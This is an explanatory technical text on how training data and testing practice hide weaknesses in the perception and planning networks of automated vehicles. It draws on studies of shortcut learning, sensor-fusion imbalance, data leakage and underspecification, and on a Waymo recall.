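A situation is missing from the training data if the operational design domain includes it but the data contain no examples of it, or too few to affect the network. Missing situations cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it receives in use.

Each kind of unusual situation is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose 1,000 kinds each occur once per 100,000 km on average, and a company records 200,000 km of driving. The recordings will contain an average of two examples of each kind, but by chance about 135 kinds will not appear at all. Cars in service will then meet one of those 135 about every 740 km. Recording twice the distance would cut the number of missing kinds to about 18. Many situations in real traffic are much rarer than this, so recordings will miss a larger share of them.

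A few examples of a rare case may also not be enough. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard loss functions weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers multiply an event's frequency by its severity. Suppose a million training images include 100 of wheelchair users, with an average loss of 3.0 on those and 0.1 on the rest. The wheelchair images make up 0.3 percent of the total loss. Cutting the loss on ordinary images by about 0.3 percent would therefore reduce the total as much as learning to detect every wheelchair user.

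Driving datasets generally contain complete data from every sensor, as Li, Ma and Li (2026) note in *ModalPatch*, so training on them usually leaves out sensor failures. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission can hurt detection. They used mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar features on an overhead grid, scored 66.9 with both sensors and 56.4 with lidar alone.

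The researchers then changed the fusion step and trained the network further on a mix of examples with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras. The lidar-only score rose to 64.5 without any new recordings, so about 8 of the 10.5 points lost came from the training and the fusion design rather than from a lack of information in the lidar data.

### Wrong or missing labels

A label is wrong if it gives an object the wrong class or outline, and missing if nobody marked the object. Random mistakes do limited harm, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a little random error in the training labels may even help a network generalise. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the network learns them.

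If annotators overlook a fraction m of the pedestrians in some group, a network trained with the usual classification loss minimises its loss on that group by outputting a confidence of 1 − m. Assume a detection threshold of 0.5. If annotators miss 5 percent of pedestrians at random, the network outputs 0.95 and still detects them. But if they miss 60 percent of people standing half hidden behind parked cars, it outputs 0.40 for everyone in that group and misses them all, including people like those the annotators marked.

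The same annotators usually label the test set too. If they missed 60 of 100 half-hidden pedestrians, a network that correctly found all 100 would be scored as having raised 60 false alarms, and developers might reject it in favour of a worse one. Some companies also use one network to label training data for another, which passes on the first network's errors.

Labels can also be accurate but describe something that the sensor cannot show. In the chest X-ray study described below, some images carried a COVID-19 label because of a laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. The researchers suspected that this explained why their networks did badly on images from other hospitals. They relabelled the images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap in performance remained, which showed that the labels were not the main cause.

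### Objects with no class

A network can only choose among the classes its developers gave it. Many networks use a standard formula, softmax, to convert their raw scores for these classes into percentages that add up to 100. If a horse on the road scores 2 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", softmax gives 67, 24 and 9 percent. It would give the same percentages for scores of −8, −9 and −10, even though these mean that the object resembles none of the classes. Abrecht and colleagues warn that such percentages are not the probability of being right, because they assume that the list of classes is complete.

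Other detectors score each class separately, so the horse can get a low score for all of them. The network then treats it as background, which may be worse than calling it a car.

Public benchmarks have such gaps by design. The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore and used in most of the experiments below, has labels for 23 classes, but its standard detection test uses ten. The test merges some classes and leaves out others, such as animals and wheelchairs, so a network can get a perfect score without detecting either.

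A wrong classification does not always matter. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Developers can also add a catch-all class, but this helps only if the later software treats objects in that class as possible hazards. Uber's software in Tempe mostly did not. Alternatively, a network can predict occupancy, estimating which parts of the surrounding space contain something solid. The planner can then avoid an object that the network cannot classify.

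### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. Training doesn't distinguish such a cue from a genuine one, because using either reduces the loss. Shortcuts are also often easier to learn than genuine cues.

The best-documented example comes from medicine, where many researchers in 2020 reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and investigated what they relied on.

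The researchers used two datasets. The first imitated those in the published work, with 408 COVID-19 images collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as how a hospital marks its images, therefore correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. The second dataset, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from one region of Spain, although from different hospitals and periods. The researchers kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data, so the networks could not succeed by recognising patients.

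DeGrave and colleagues scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks averaged 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own datasets, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. The networks thus lost 47 and 60 percent of their advantage over guessing, and simpler networks did no better.

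To find the shortcuts, the researchers mapped which parts of each image most affected the result. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They then tested these cues by editing images. When they gave one negative image the side marker from a positive one, the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. The reverse swap had less effect, leaving the positive image's estimate at nearly 99 percent. Both changes were larger than almost all of those from 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, so editing alone did not explain the effect.

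DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is partly an inference, because about half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that also work there, such as the patient's sex or position. But the networks did use some real signs in the lungs.

Better data collection can remove shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, used networks designed to respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could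 still contain other shortcuts. Janizek told Physics World that better data had a sizable effect on performance and new network designs a limited one.

The faulty networks probably harmed few patients, if any. Healthcare in Europe quotes DeGrave as saying that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals relied on laboratory tests.

Networks can learn similar shortcuts from driving data. If most pedestrians in a dataset are near crosswalks, a network may treat a crosswalk as evidence of a pedestrian and be less sure of pedestrians elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network classified a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar onto the picture.

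### The story of the tanks and the weather

In the usual version of a much older and more famous example, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story dating back to 1992, concludes that it probably never happened. No version leads to an original report. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty forest, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

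The story probably began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting to a speaker that the speaker's tank-detecting network might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one appears to have confirmed his suggestion. Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall built an early network to find tanks in aerial photographs around that time, but neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Their method also discarded overall brightness before classifying an image.

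The X-ray study makes the same point with published data, a control experiment and results that others can repeat.

### What accident reports leave out

No public accident report covered here establishes that training data caused a crash. In the Tempe crash, the training data may have contained too few examples of people pushing bicycles across an open road, but poor labels or a learned shortcut could also explain why the network never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's published account does not describe Uber's training examples.

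The recall filings on the Cruise bus crash and the towed pickup in Phoenix attribute both to wrong predictions but don't describe how the companies had trained the prediction software. Training details are also missing from the public parts of Cruise's redacted documents, and Tesla's answers to NHTSA are unpublished.

To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many similar examples the training set contained and how annotators had labelled them. They could test this more strongly by adding such examples, retraining the network and replaying the crash. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash tested many changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of training data.

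### Why one sensor can dominate joint training

In networks that fuse sensors, developers usually jointly train the camera branch, the lidar branch and the layers that combine them, using a single loss for the final output. If one branch soon produces good predictions, the loss becomes small and the other branch has little left to learn from.

A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose that both sensors detect a pedestrian perfectly, but the lidar's signal arrives at the fusion step with a strength of 3 and the camera's with a strength of 1. The network multiplies them by adjustable weights a and b, and its output should be 1:

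output = 3a + b, loss = (1 − 3a − b)²

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Both gradients contain the same error, 1 − 3a − b, but a's gradient is three times as large because its signal is three times as strong. If both weights start at zero, a grows three times as fast as b. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

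The output is then 1 with both sensors and 0.9 with lidar alone, but only 0.1 with the camera alone. A network trained on the camera alone would have reached b = 1 and an output of 1. The camera's data were good enough, but the lidar had removed the error before the camera's weight could grow further.

In *Representation Space Constrained Learning with Modality Decoupling for Multimodal Object Detection*, Shao and Shi (2025) derive a similar result for detectors that combine visible and infrared images. For a real object, the gradient that reaches each branch is proportional to the error, which is one minus the network's confidence. If a camera alone would give a confidence of 0.5 and a second sensor raises it to 0.95, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the camera branch learns from that example a tenth as fast. They argue that this affects the weaker sensor most. Their derivation simplifies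 a real detector, for instance by treating fusion as the addition of two signals.

*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) summarises proofs that, in simplified models, a network trained jointly on several inputs can go through a phase in which it learns from only one of them, and can finish training without ever learning from some of the others. According to *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026), the network's random starting values also influence which inputs it learns from. Two training runs on the same data could therefore leave different branches weak.

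### A weak camera branch behind a good score

In *UBD-Bench*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in ten camera-lidar networks covering four driving tasks. They froze the camera branch from a jointly trained network and trained a new output stage on top, then did the same with a camera branch trained alone and compared the two.

The camera branch performed worse in every comparison when trained jointly than when trained alone. In BEVFusion, it scored 11.6 mAP on object detection after joint training and 33.5 when trained alone. In CMT, a network that uses attention to combine the sensors, it scored 10.5 and 36.4. CMT's lidar branch hardly changed, scoring 61.9 after joint training and 61.6 alone. The camera branch's score dropped much less in some other tasks, so the size of the effect depends on what the network has to predict.

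The researchers also retrained more and more of BEVFusion's camera branch to locate the damage. Retraining the layers between the image network and the overhead grid cut the deficit from 21.9 points to 9.6. The remaining deficit came from the layers that extract basic features from the image.

A weak camera branch can matter even when the lidar works. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) recorded which sensor detected each of about 400,000 labelled objects. The camera alone detected 16.8 percent of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. These camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 m, where designers usually rely on lidar.

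### What remains when a sensor fails

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors after removing all the data from one type of sensor. The table gives mAP for seven of them. Developers prepared the last three for a missing sensor through training, design or both.

| Detector | Prepared for a missing sensor | Both sensors | Lidar removed | Cameras removed |
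|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | No | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | No | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepInteraction | No | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| UniTR | No | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| UniBEV | Yes | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | Yes | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| CMT | Yes | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |

A detector's score with both sensors does not predict its score without lidar. UniTR has the highest score in the table but becomes useless without lidar, even though an older detector designed for cameras alone scores 34.9. Losing the cameras does much less harm.

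The zeros have other causes besides joint training. TransFusion, for example, uses lidar data to choose where to look for objects, so it cannot start without them. The experiment by Essl and colleagues separates the causes better. With cameras alone, their version of BEVFusion scored 1.1 at first and 20.0 after they changed the fusion step and trained it with missing sensors. The score may have stayed well below 35 because they kept the image-processing layers fixed, which are among the layers that Liu and colleagues found to be damaged.

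CMT's results are harder to reconcile. In the table, it scores 38.3 without lidar, but Liu and colleagues got only 10.5 from its camera branch. They may have used a version that wasn't trained with sensors missing, or their new output stage may have made poor use of the branch.

Real sensors often fail for a moment and then recover. Li and colleagues removed data from each of the two sensors at random and independently, so sometimes both were missing. CMT's score fell from 70.1 to 60.5 when each sensor lost 10 percent of its data, to 42.9 at 30 percent and to 27.2 at 50 percent. UniBEV started lower, at 64.2, but was ahead at 30 percent loss, with 48.9. The better choice therefore depends on how often the sensors fail, so a developer cannot make it using only a benchmark with perfect sensors.

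*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that a network can perform worse with an added corrupted sensor than with one good sensor alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points on a task that assigns every lidar point to a class and an object. BEVFusion may have the same problem. In tests by Essl and colleagues, severe simulated fog cut its score on a broader nuScenes measure from 70.3 to 34.5, while removing the cameras cut it only to 53.6. The simulated fog may also have degraded the lidar data, so corrupted camera images may not explain the whole difference.

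### Dropping sensors during training

The most direct remedy for a dominant sensor is to remove its input at random during training, so that the remaining branch has to reduce the loss by itself. This method is known as sensor dropout. Park and colleagues, for example, removed the camera input in a third of cases and the lidar input in another third.

In the toy example, training equally with both sensors, with lidar alone and with camera alone raises each sensor's contribution to 0.67. The camera's contribution no longer collapses, but the output with both sensors is now 1.33 instead of 1. Averaging the two signals when both are present solves this, because each sensor can then contribute 1 and the output is still 1. Essl and colleagues used this kind of averaging, and it gave the best overall results of the four fusion methods they tried.

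Their version's accuracy changed little when both sensors were working, rising 0.5 points in mAP and falling 0.6 on the broader measure. The main drawback was in training, where the network had to process each example three times, once for each combination of sensors.

Training with missing sensors did little to help the network handle corrupted sensor data. The retrained network kept an average of 76.8 percent of its normal score across five kinds of corruption, compared with 74.9 percent for BEVFusion. A network trained to work without a camera may still rely on foggy images. The method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* instead estimates how reliable the image features are and gives less weight to poor ones. It lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong alternative.

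Developers can also combine dropout with a different design. Park and colleagues gave their detector separate output stages for camera, lidar and both together, and trained it to choose one for each possible object. It beat CMT by 4.2 points without lidar and by 1.9 without cameras. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) combine dropout with inverse-variance weighting in *MambaFusion*, where the network estimates each sensor's uncertainty at every point of the overhead grid. They report better robustness to calibration noise and sparse data, but they also made many other changes, so the result does not show how much dropout contributed.

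Li and colleagues avoided retraining the detector by adding a module that predicts missing features from the last six frames. With 30 percent of the data missing, the module raised CMT's score from 42.9 to 58.8. It helped BEVFusion less, adding 3.7 points with 50 percent missing. Such a module can help the detector keep track of a car it has already detected during a short gap in the data, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian who first appears while both sensors are out.

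### Balancing what the branches learn

Another approach keeps all the sensors on and changes how fast each branch of the network learns. Some methods reduce the stronger branch's gradients so that the weaker one can catch up. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* notes that slowing the stronger branch has worked better than only speeding up the weaker one.

The evidence for this approach is less direct. *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB-Infrared Perception* (2026) compared four detectors that combine colour and infrared images, and found that those with more balanced gradients performed better. Four detectors are too few to rule out other explanations for the difference in performance. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns a different task, cites theoretical work suggesting that adjusting gradients cannot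 fully correct the bias left when one input dominates early in training.

Liu and colleagues trained a camera-only network, then added a separate loss that penalised the fusion network's camera branch when its features differed from those of the camera-only network. In object detection, the camera branch's score rose by 20.4 points to 32.5, almost as high as when the branch was trained alone. The complete networks improved less, by 4.0 points in occupancy prediction, 2.5 in road mapping and 0.6 in labelling the road surface.

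This method requires training an extra network but adds no computation in the vehicle. The researchers tested the complete networks with the lidar working, so their results do not show how well these networks would perform without it.

### Collecting rare cases and checking labels

If none of the sensors recorded a situation, balancing the branches cannot add it to the training data. Developers can search their fleets' recordings for rare cases, stage them on a test track or simulate them. Staged scenes lack variety, and simulated images differ from real ones in ways that a network can learn as shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek advise each hospital to contribute both positive and negative images. The equivalent for driving would be to record scenes with and without the rare object in each place and with each camera.

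Repeating rare examples is cheaper but makes the network overestimate how common they are. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, and developers repeat those images until they make up about one in 100. The network then processes an image containing a dark shape that is 50 times as common in images with such a person as in those without. The true chance that the shape is a person is about 0.5 percent, but the network will estimate about a third. Unless developers correct for this, the car will brake for many shadows. They may accept some needless braking, since missing a person is far worse.

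Auditing every label in a large dataset is slow. The nuScenes dataset has 1.4 million labelled boxes, and checking each for 30 seconds would take about 11,700 hours. A random sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If reviewers check 300 labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. But that sample would probably contain no wheelchair users, so reviewers need separate samples for rare groups.

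Reviewers can save time by starting with labels that differ from a trained network's predictions. This finds random slips, but not the half-hidden pedestrians that annotators routinely skip, because the network has learned to skip them too. Comparing the labels with data from another sensor can find those pedestrians. If the lidar shows a person-sized cluster of points where the image has no box, a reviewer should check the image again.

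## Why a good test score can hide a dangerous weakness

Mislabelled pedestrians and weak camera branches would do less harm if developers always found them before release, and the held-out test is partly meant to find them. The reasoning behind it is that a network that did well on the test will do well on the road. This follows only if several other things are true:

1. The test data are separate from the training data.
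2. The test data resemble what the network will meet in use.
3. The average score reflects the danger.
4. Networks with equal scores behave alike.
5. A good score for one component means that the whole vehicle will behave well.

Any of these can be false while the score stays high.

### The same patients in training and testing

Leakage occurs when training gives a network information about the test cases that it would not have in real use, such as when near-identical video frames appear in both the training and test sets. Medical researchers have clearly measured the effect on test scores by scoring the same network design before and after removing the leak.

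*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The study used five-minute recordings, cut into two-second pieces, from 49 patients with the disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. When the researchers divided the pieces at random between training and testing, the network classified 99.8 percent of the test pieces correctly. When they kept all of each person's pieces in the same set, it classified 53.0 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

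With the random split, about 135 of each person's 150 pieces were in the training set, so the network could learn to recognise the person and recall the diagnosis. Recognising the person helps less if the answer changes during the recording, as in a second experiment on detecting epileptic seizures, but the score there still fell from 79.1 to 65.1 percent.

The mistake is common. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 published EEG studies had clearly avoided it. *MalariaNet* describes the same problem in a popular set of 27,558 blood-cell images from about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split the images cell by cell, as the first version of the *MalariaNet* study did.

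*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how software can search for near-copies by giving each image a short fingerprint and comparing the fingerprints. This method will find neighbouring video frames but will probably miss two pictures of the same junction taken months apart.

### Streets that the network has already seen

Testing a network on junctions it saw in training can hide a weakness, because the network can memorise the layout of a street. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark made from drives recorded in four cities. A planner receives data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. It gets a score from 0 to 100, which usually drops to zero if the plan causes a collision or leaves the road. In the original split between training and test data, 89.6 percent of the test scenes lay within 4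 m of a training scene.

The researchers made a new split with separate areas for training and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2 percent. They trained each planner once on each split, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the version trained on the original split had often seen other drives along the same street.

| Planner | Input | Original split | Separate areas | Loss |
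|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP has no sensors that could recognise a place, so its loss is a rough measure of the effect of changing the training data alone. The other planners lost points mostly on familiar streets. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere. Planners trained on the original split also drew road layouts that were not visible to any camera.

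Leakage can mislead engineers about both how good a network is and what improves it. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports tests of networks that map the road from sensor data. The best camera-based network scored 72.7 on the original nuScenes split and 26.2 on a split with separate training and test areas. Training it on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the separate one.

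Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, doubt that memorised places explain much of a planner's score. They trained the planner DrivoR without data from Pittsburgh, and its score in that city on the second version of NAVSIM rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes from the first version, and both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. The two results may be compatible, because the planners differed and the second version includes computer-generated views from positions where no car had recorded data. Nobody has yet tested whether memorised streets raise scores on those generated views as they do on recordings.

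Memorising streets could even help a robotaxi that never leaves them, at least until roadworks change the layout. Poh and colleagues found places where planners trained on the original split reproduced the map from their training data even though the cameras showed something else.

### Data from a new site

A test set can be free of leakage and still not represent the places where a system will be used. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from elsewhere, including a hospital network in Indiana. As in the COVID-19 study, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

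| Trained on | New patients, same source | Patients from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The 0.931 score is misleading. The same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Pooling the two made the test easier because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Ranking images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have scored 0.861. Another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut.

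To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. A developer choosing between these networks by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

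The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the drop from 0.750 to 0.725 could easily be due to chance.

Data can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network scored 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that covered almost a year more. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, and a network identified which of the two each image came from without error.

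A carmaker faces the same problem when it changes its camera supplier or enters a new city. It can estimate the effect by training without data from one city or camera model, then testing on that data. It should repeat this with several cities, since one may be unusually easy.

### What an average hides

Suppose a car's perception software processes 100,000 test frames, and the camera and radar disagree in 100 of them. Version A is right on 99.5 percent of the ordinary frames and 40 percent of the frames where the sensors disagree, so it gets 99,400 + 40 frames right, or 99.44 percent. Version B is slightly better on ordinary frames and always wrong when the sensors disagree.

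| | Ordinary frames (99,900) | Sensors disagree (100) | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 99.5% | 40% | 99.44% |
| Version B | 99.6% | 0% | 99.50% |

Version B has the better average score, so a team that always releases the higher-scoring version would release it. The frames in which the sensors disagree are too few to affect that average, but they may be the ones in which a person is about to step into the road.

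The middle columns give a separate score for each slice, a defined subset of the test cases. These scores show the weakness immediately, but they require each frame to be labelled with its condition. Engineers can define slices by lighting, weather, type of object or which sensors agree. Abrecht and colleagues also recommend measures that reflect how dangerous each error is, because missing a pedestrian 10 m away matters more than missing one 150 m away.

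In the NAVSIM results, for example, DiffusionDrive's average score fell by 6.1 points on unfamiliar streets, mostly because it scored zero in more scenes. The share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent, while the average for the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

### How many cases a slice needs

Small slices of the test data give imprecise scores. If software is right in 40 of 100 independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 50 percent, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem. If it is right in 4 of 10, the interval runs from 12 to 74 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

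Showing that a slice is safe takes many more cases than showing that it is dangerous. The next table gives the number of independent cases needed for 95 percent confidence that the software's success rate meets or exceeds the target.

| Target | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers refer to independent cases, but video frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last just over three seconds and could all show the same cyclist, so the slice in the example might contain only one independent case. If a fleet's sensors disagree about once every 500 km, collecting 299 separate encounters would take about 150,000 km of driving. Poh and colleagues allowed for this kind of dependence by calculating uncertainty from whole drives.

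Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If a team checks 100 equally good slices, about five will look significantly different from the average by chance. The team should test those slices again on fresh data before retraining anything.

Testing on slices also finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. The Mount Sinai researchers learned that the emergency department's images had inverted colours only after looking through them by hand. Reading through a sample of failures may reveal a common factor that nobody had thought to test for.

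### Networks with equal scores

Training starts from random parameter values, so repeating it gives a different network, and many such networks can have nearly the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. The training data and the test do not determine which of these networks the developer gets.

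The researchers trained 50 networks to name the object in a photograph, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of the 50 networks got about 14 percent right and the best about 25. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict whether it would do better than the others on the pixelated ones.

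A larger network trained on far more data was more accurate but had the same problem. Across 30 versions, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on photographs with very low contrast.

The team found something similar in ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical confidence levels for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. This evidence is weaker because only 287 images came from the new camera type.

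Distribution shift caused more of the loss in the pixelation experiment than underspecification did. All 50 networks did badly, and choosing the best one would have recovered only about 5 of the 56 points lost. But underspecification makes the result of retraining unpredictable. A carmaker that retrains a network for a routine update could get the same overall score but worse performance in fog, so it has to repeat the slice tests on the exact network it will install.

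A developer can also train several networks, keep the one that does best on difficult slices, and then score it on fresh cases.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

Good perception scores do not guarantee good driving, because later software has to use the output correctly. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of collision could occur only if four conditions held at once:

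- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score. It is probably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, which helps a car avoid braking hard for a plastic bag. The software had to detect the pole to score it, so it would probably have passed a test that only counted detected objects. The planner might also have passed a test if it was supposed to ignore objects with a low score.

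The filing gives no cause for the low score and does not mention a conflict between sensors, so there is no basis for calling the crash a fusion failure. The map also contributed. Waymo's remedy included adding road edges near poles to make the map meet the company's own specifications, which implies that it had not met them everywhere.

Testing the whole car could have exposed the combination, but only if the test made the car pull over beside a pole with nothing else around it. A car driving down the middle of the alley would have passed the pole safely. The recall covered 672 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, though the filing does not give the date the flaw first appeared. Removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented this type of crash, and Waymo changed both the software and the map.

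### Recorded data and driving with feedback

Many tests of driving software are open-loop tests, in which the software responds to a recording that continues unchanged whatever action it proposes. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the software's action changes what the sensors detect next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) call these offline and online testing in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, and note that developers typically start with offline tests right after training.

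Small errors can accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose a planner makes ten plans a second, and each moves the car 2 cm too far to the left. In a test on recorded driving, every new plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error is never more than 2 cm. On the road, the car would be 1 m off after five seconds if nothing corrected it. Its cameras would then show the lane from an angle that was probably rare in the training data, which could make the next plans worse.

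Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for the same methods in open-loop and closed-loop tests. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Across seven methods, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A good predictor would have a correlation close to −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. With only seven methods, this result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

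NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving, apparently because the simulator penalised its slow, cautious style. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45. This doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to measure.

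Löwens and colleagues show more directly that a planner can score well on a recorded test without current camera images. They replaced the images DrivoR normally receives with stored data from earlier drives at the same place. This data could show the road layout but not whether a pedestrian was crossing. The modified planner still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original.

The researchers attribute this to the short test and the information the planner starts with. The planner receives the car's speed and acceleration, so if the human driver had begun to brake for a red light, it could keep braking for the remaining four seconds. The planner also drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense.

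| Test | With cameras | With stored data only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, recorded | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, recorded | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 |

The last row shows that closed-loop testing alone is not enough. HUGSIM's scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, on which a planner seldom has to react to anyone. The RealEngine tests are small (14 recorded scenes and 21 with added road users), but the gap grew as the planner had more to react to.

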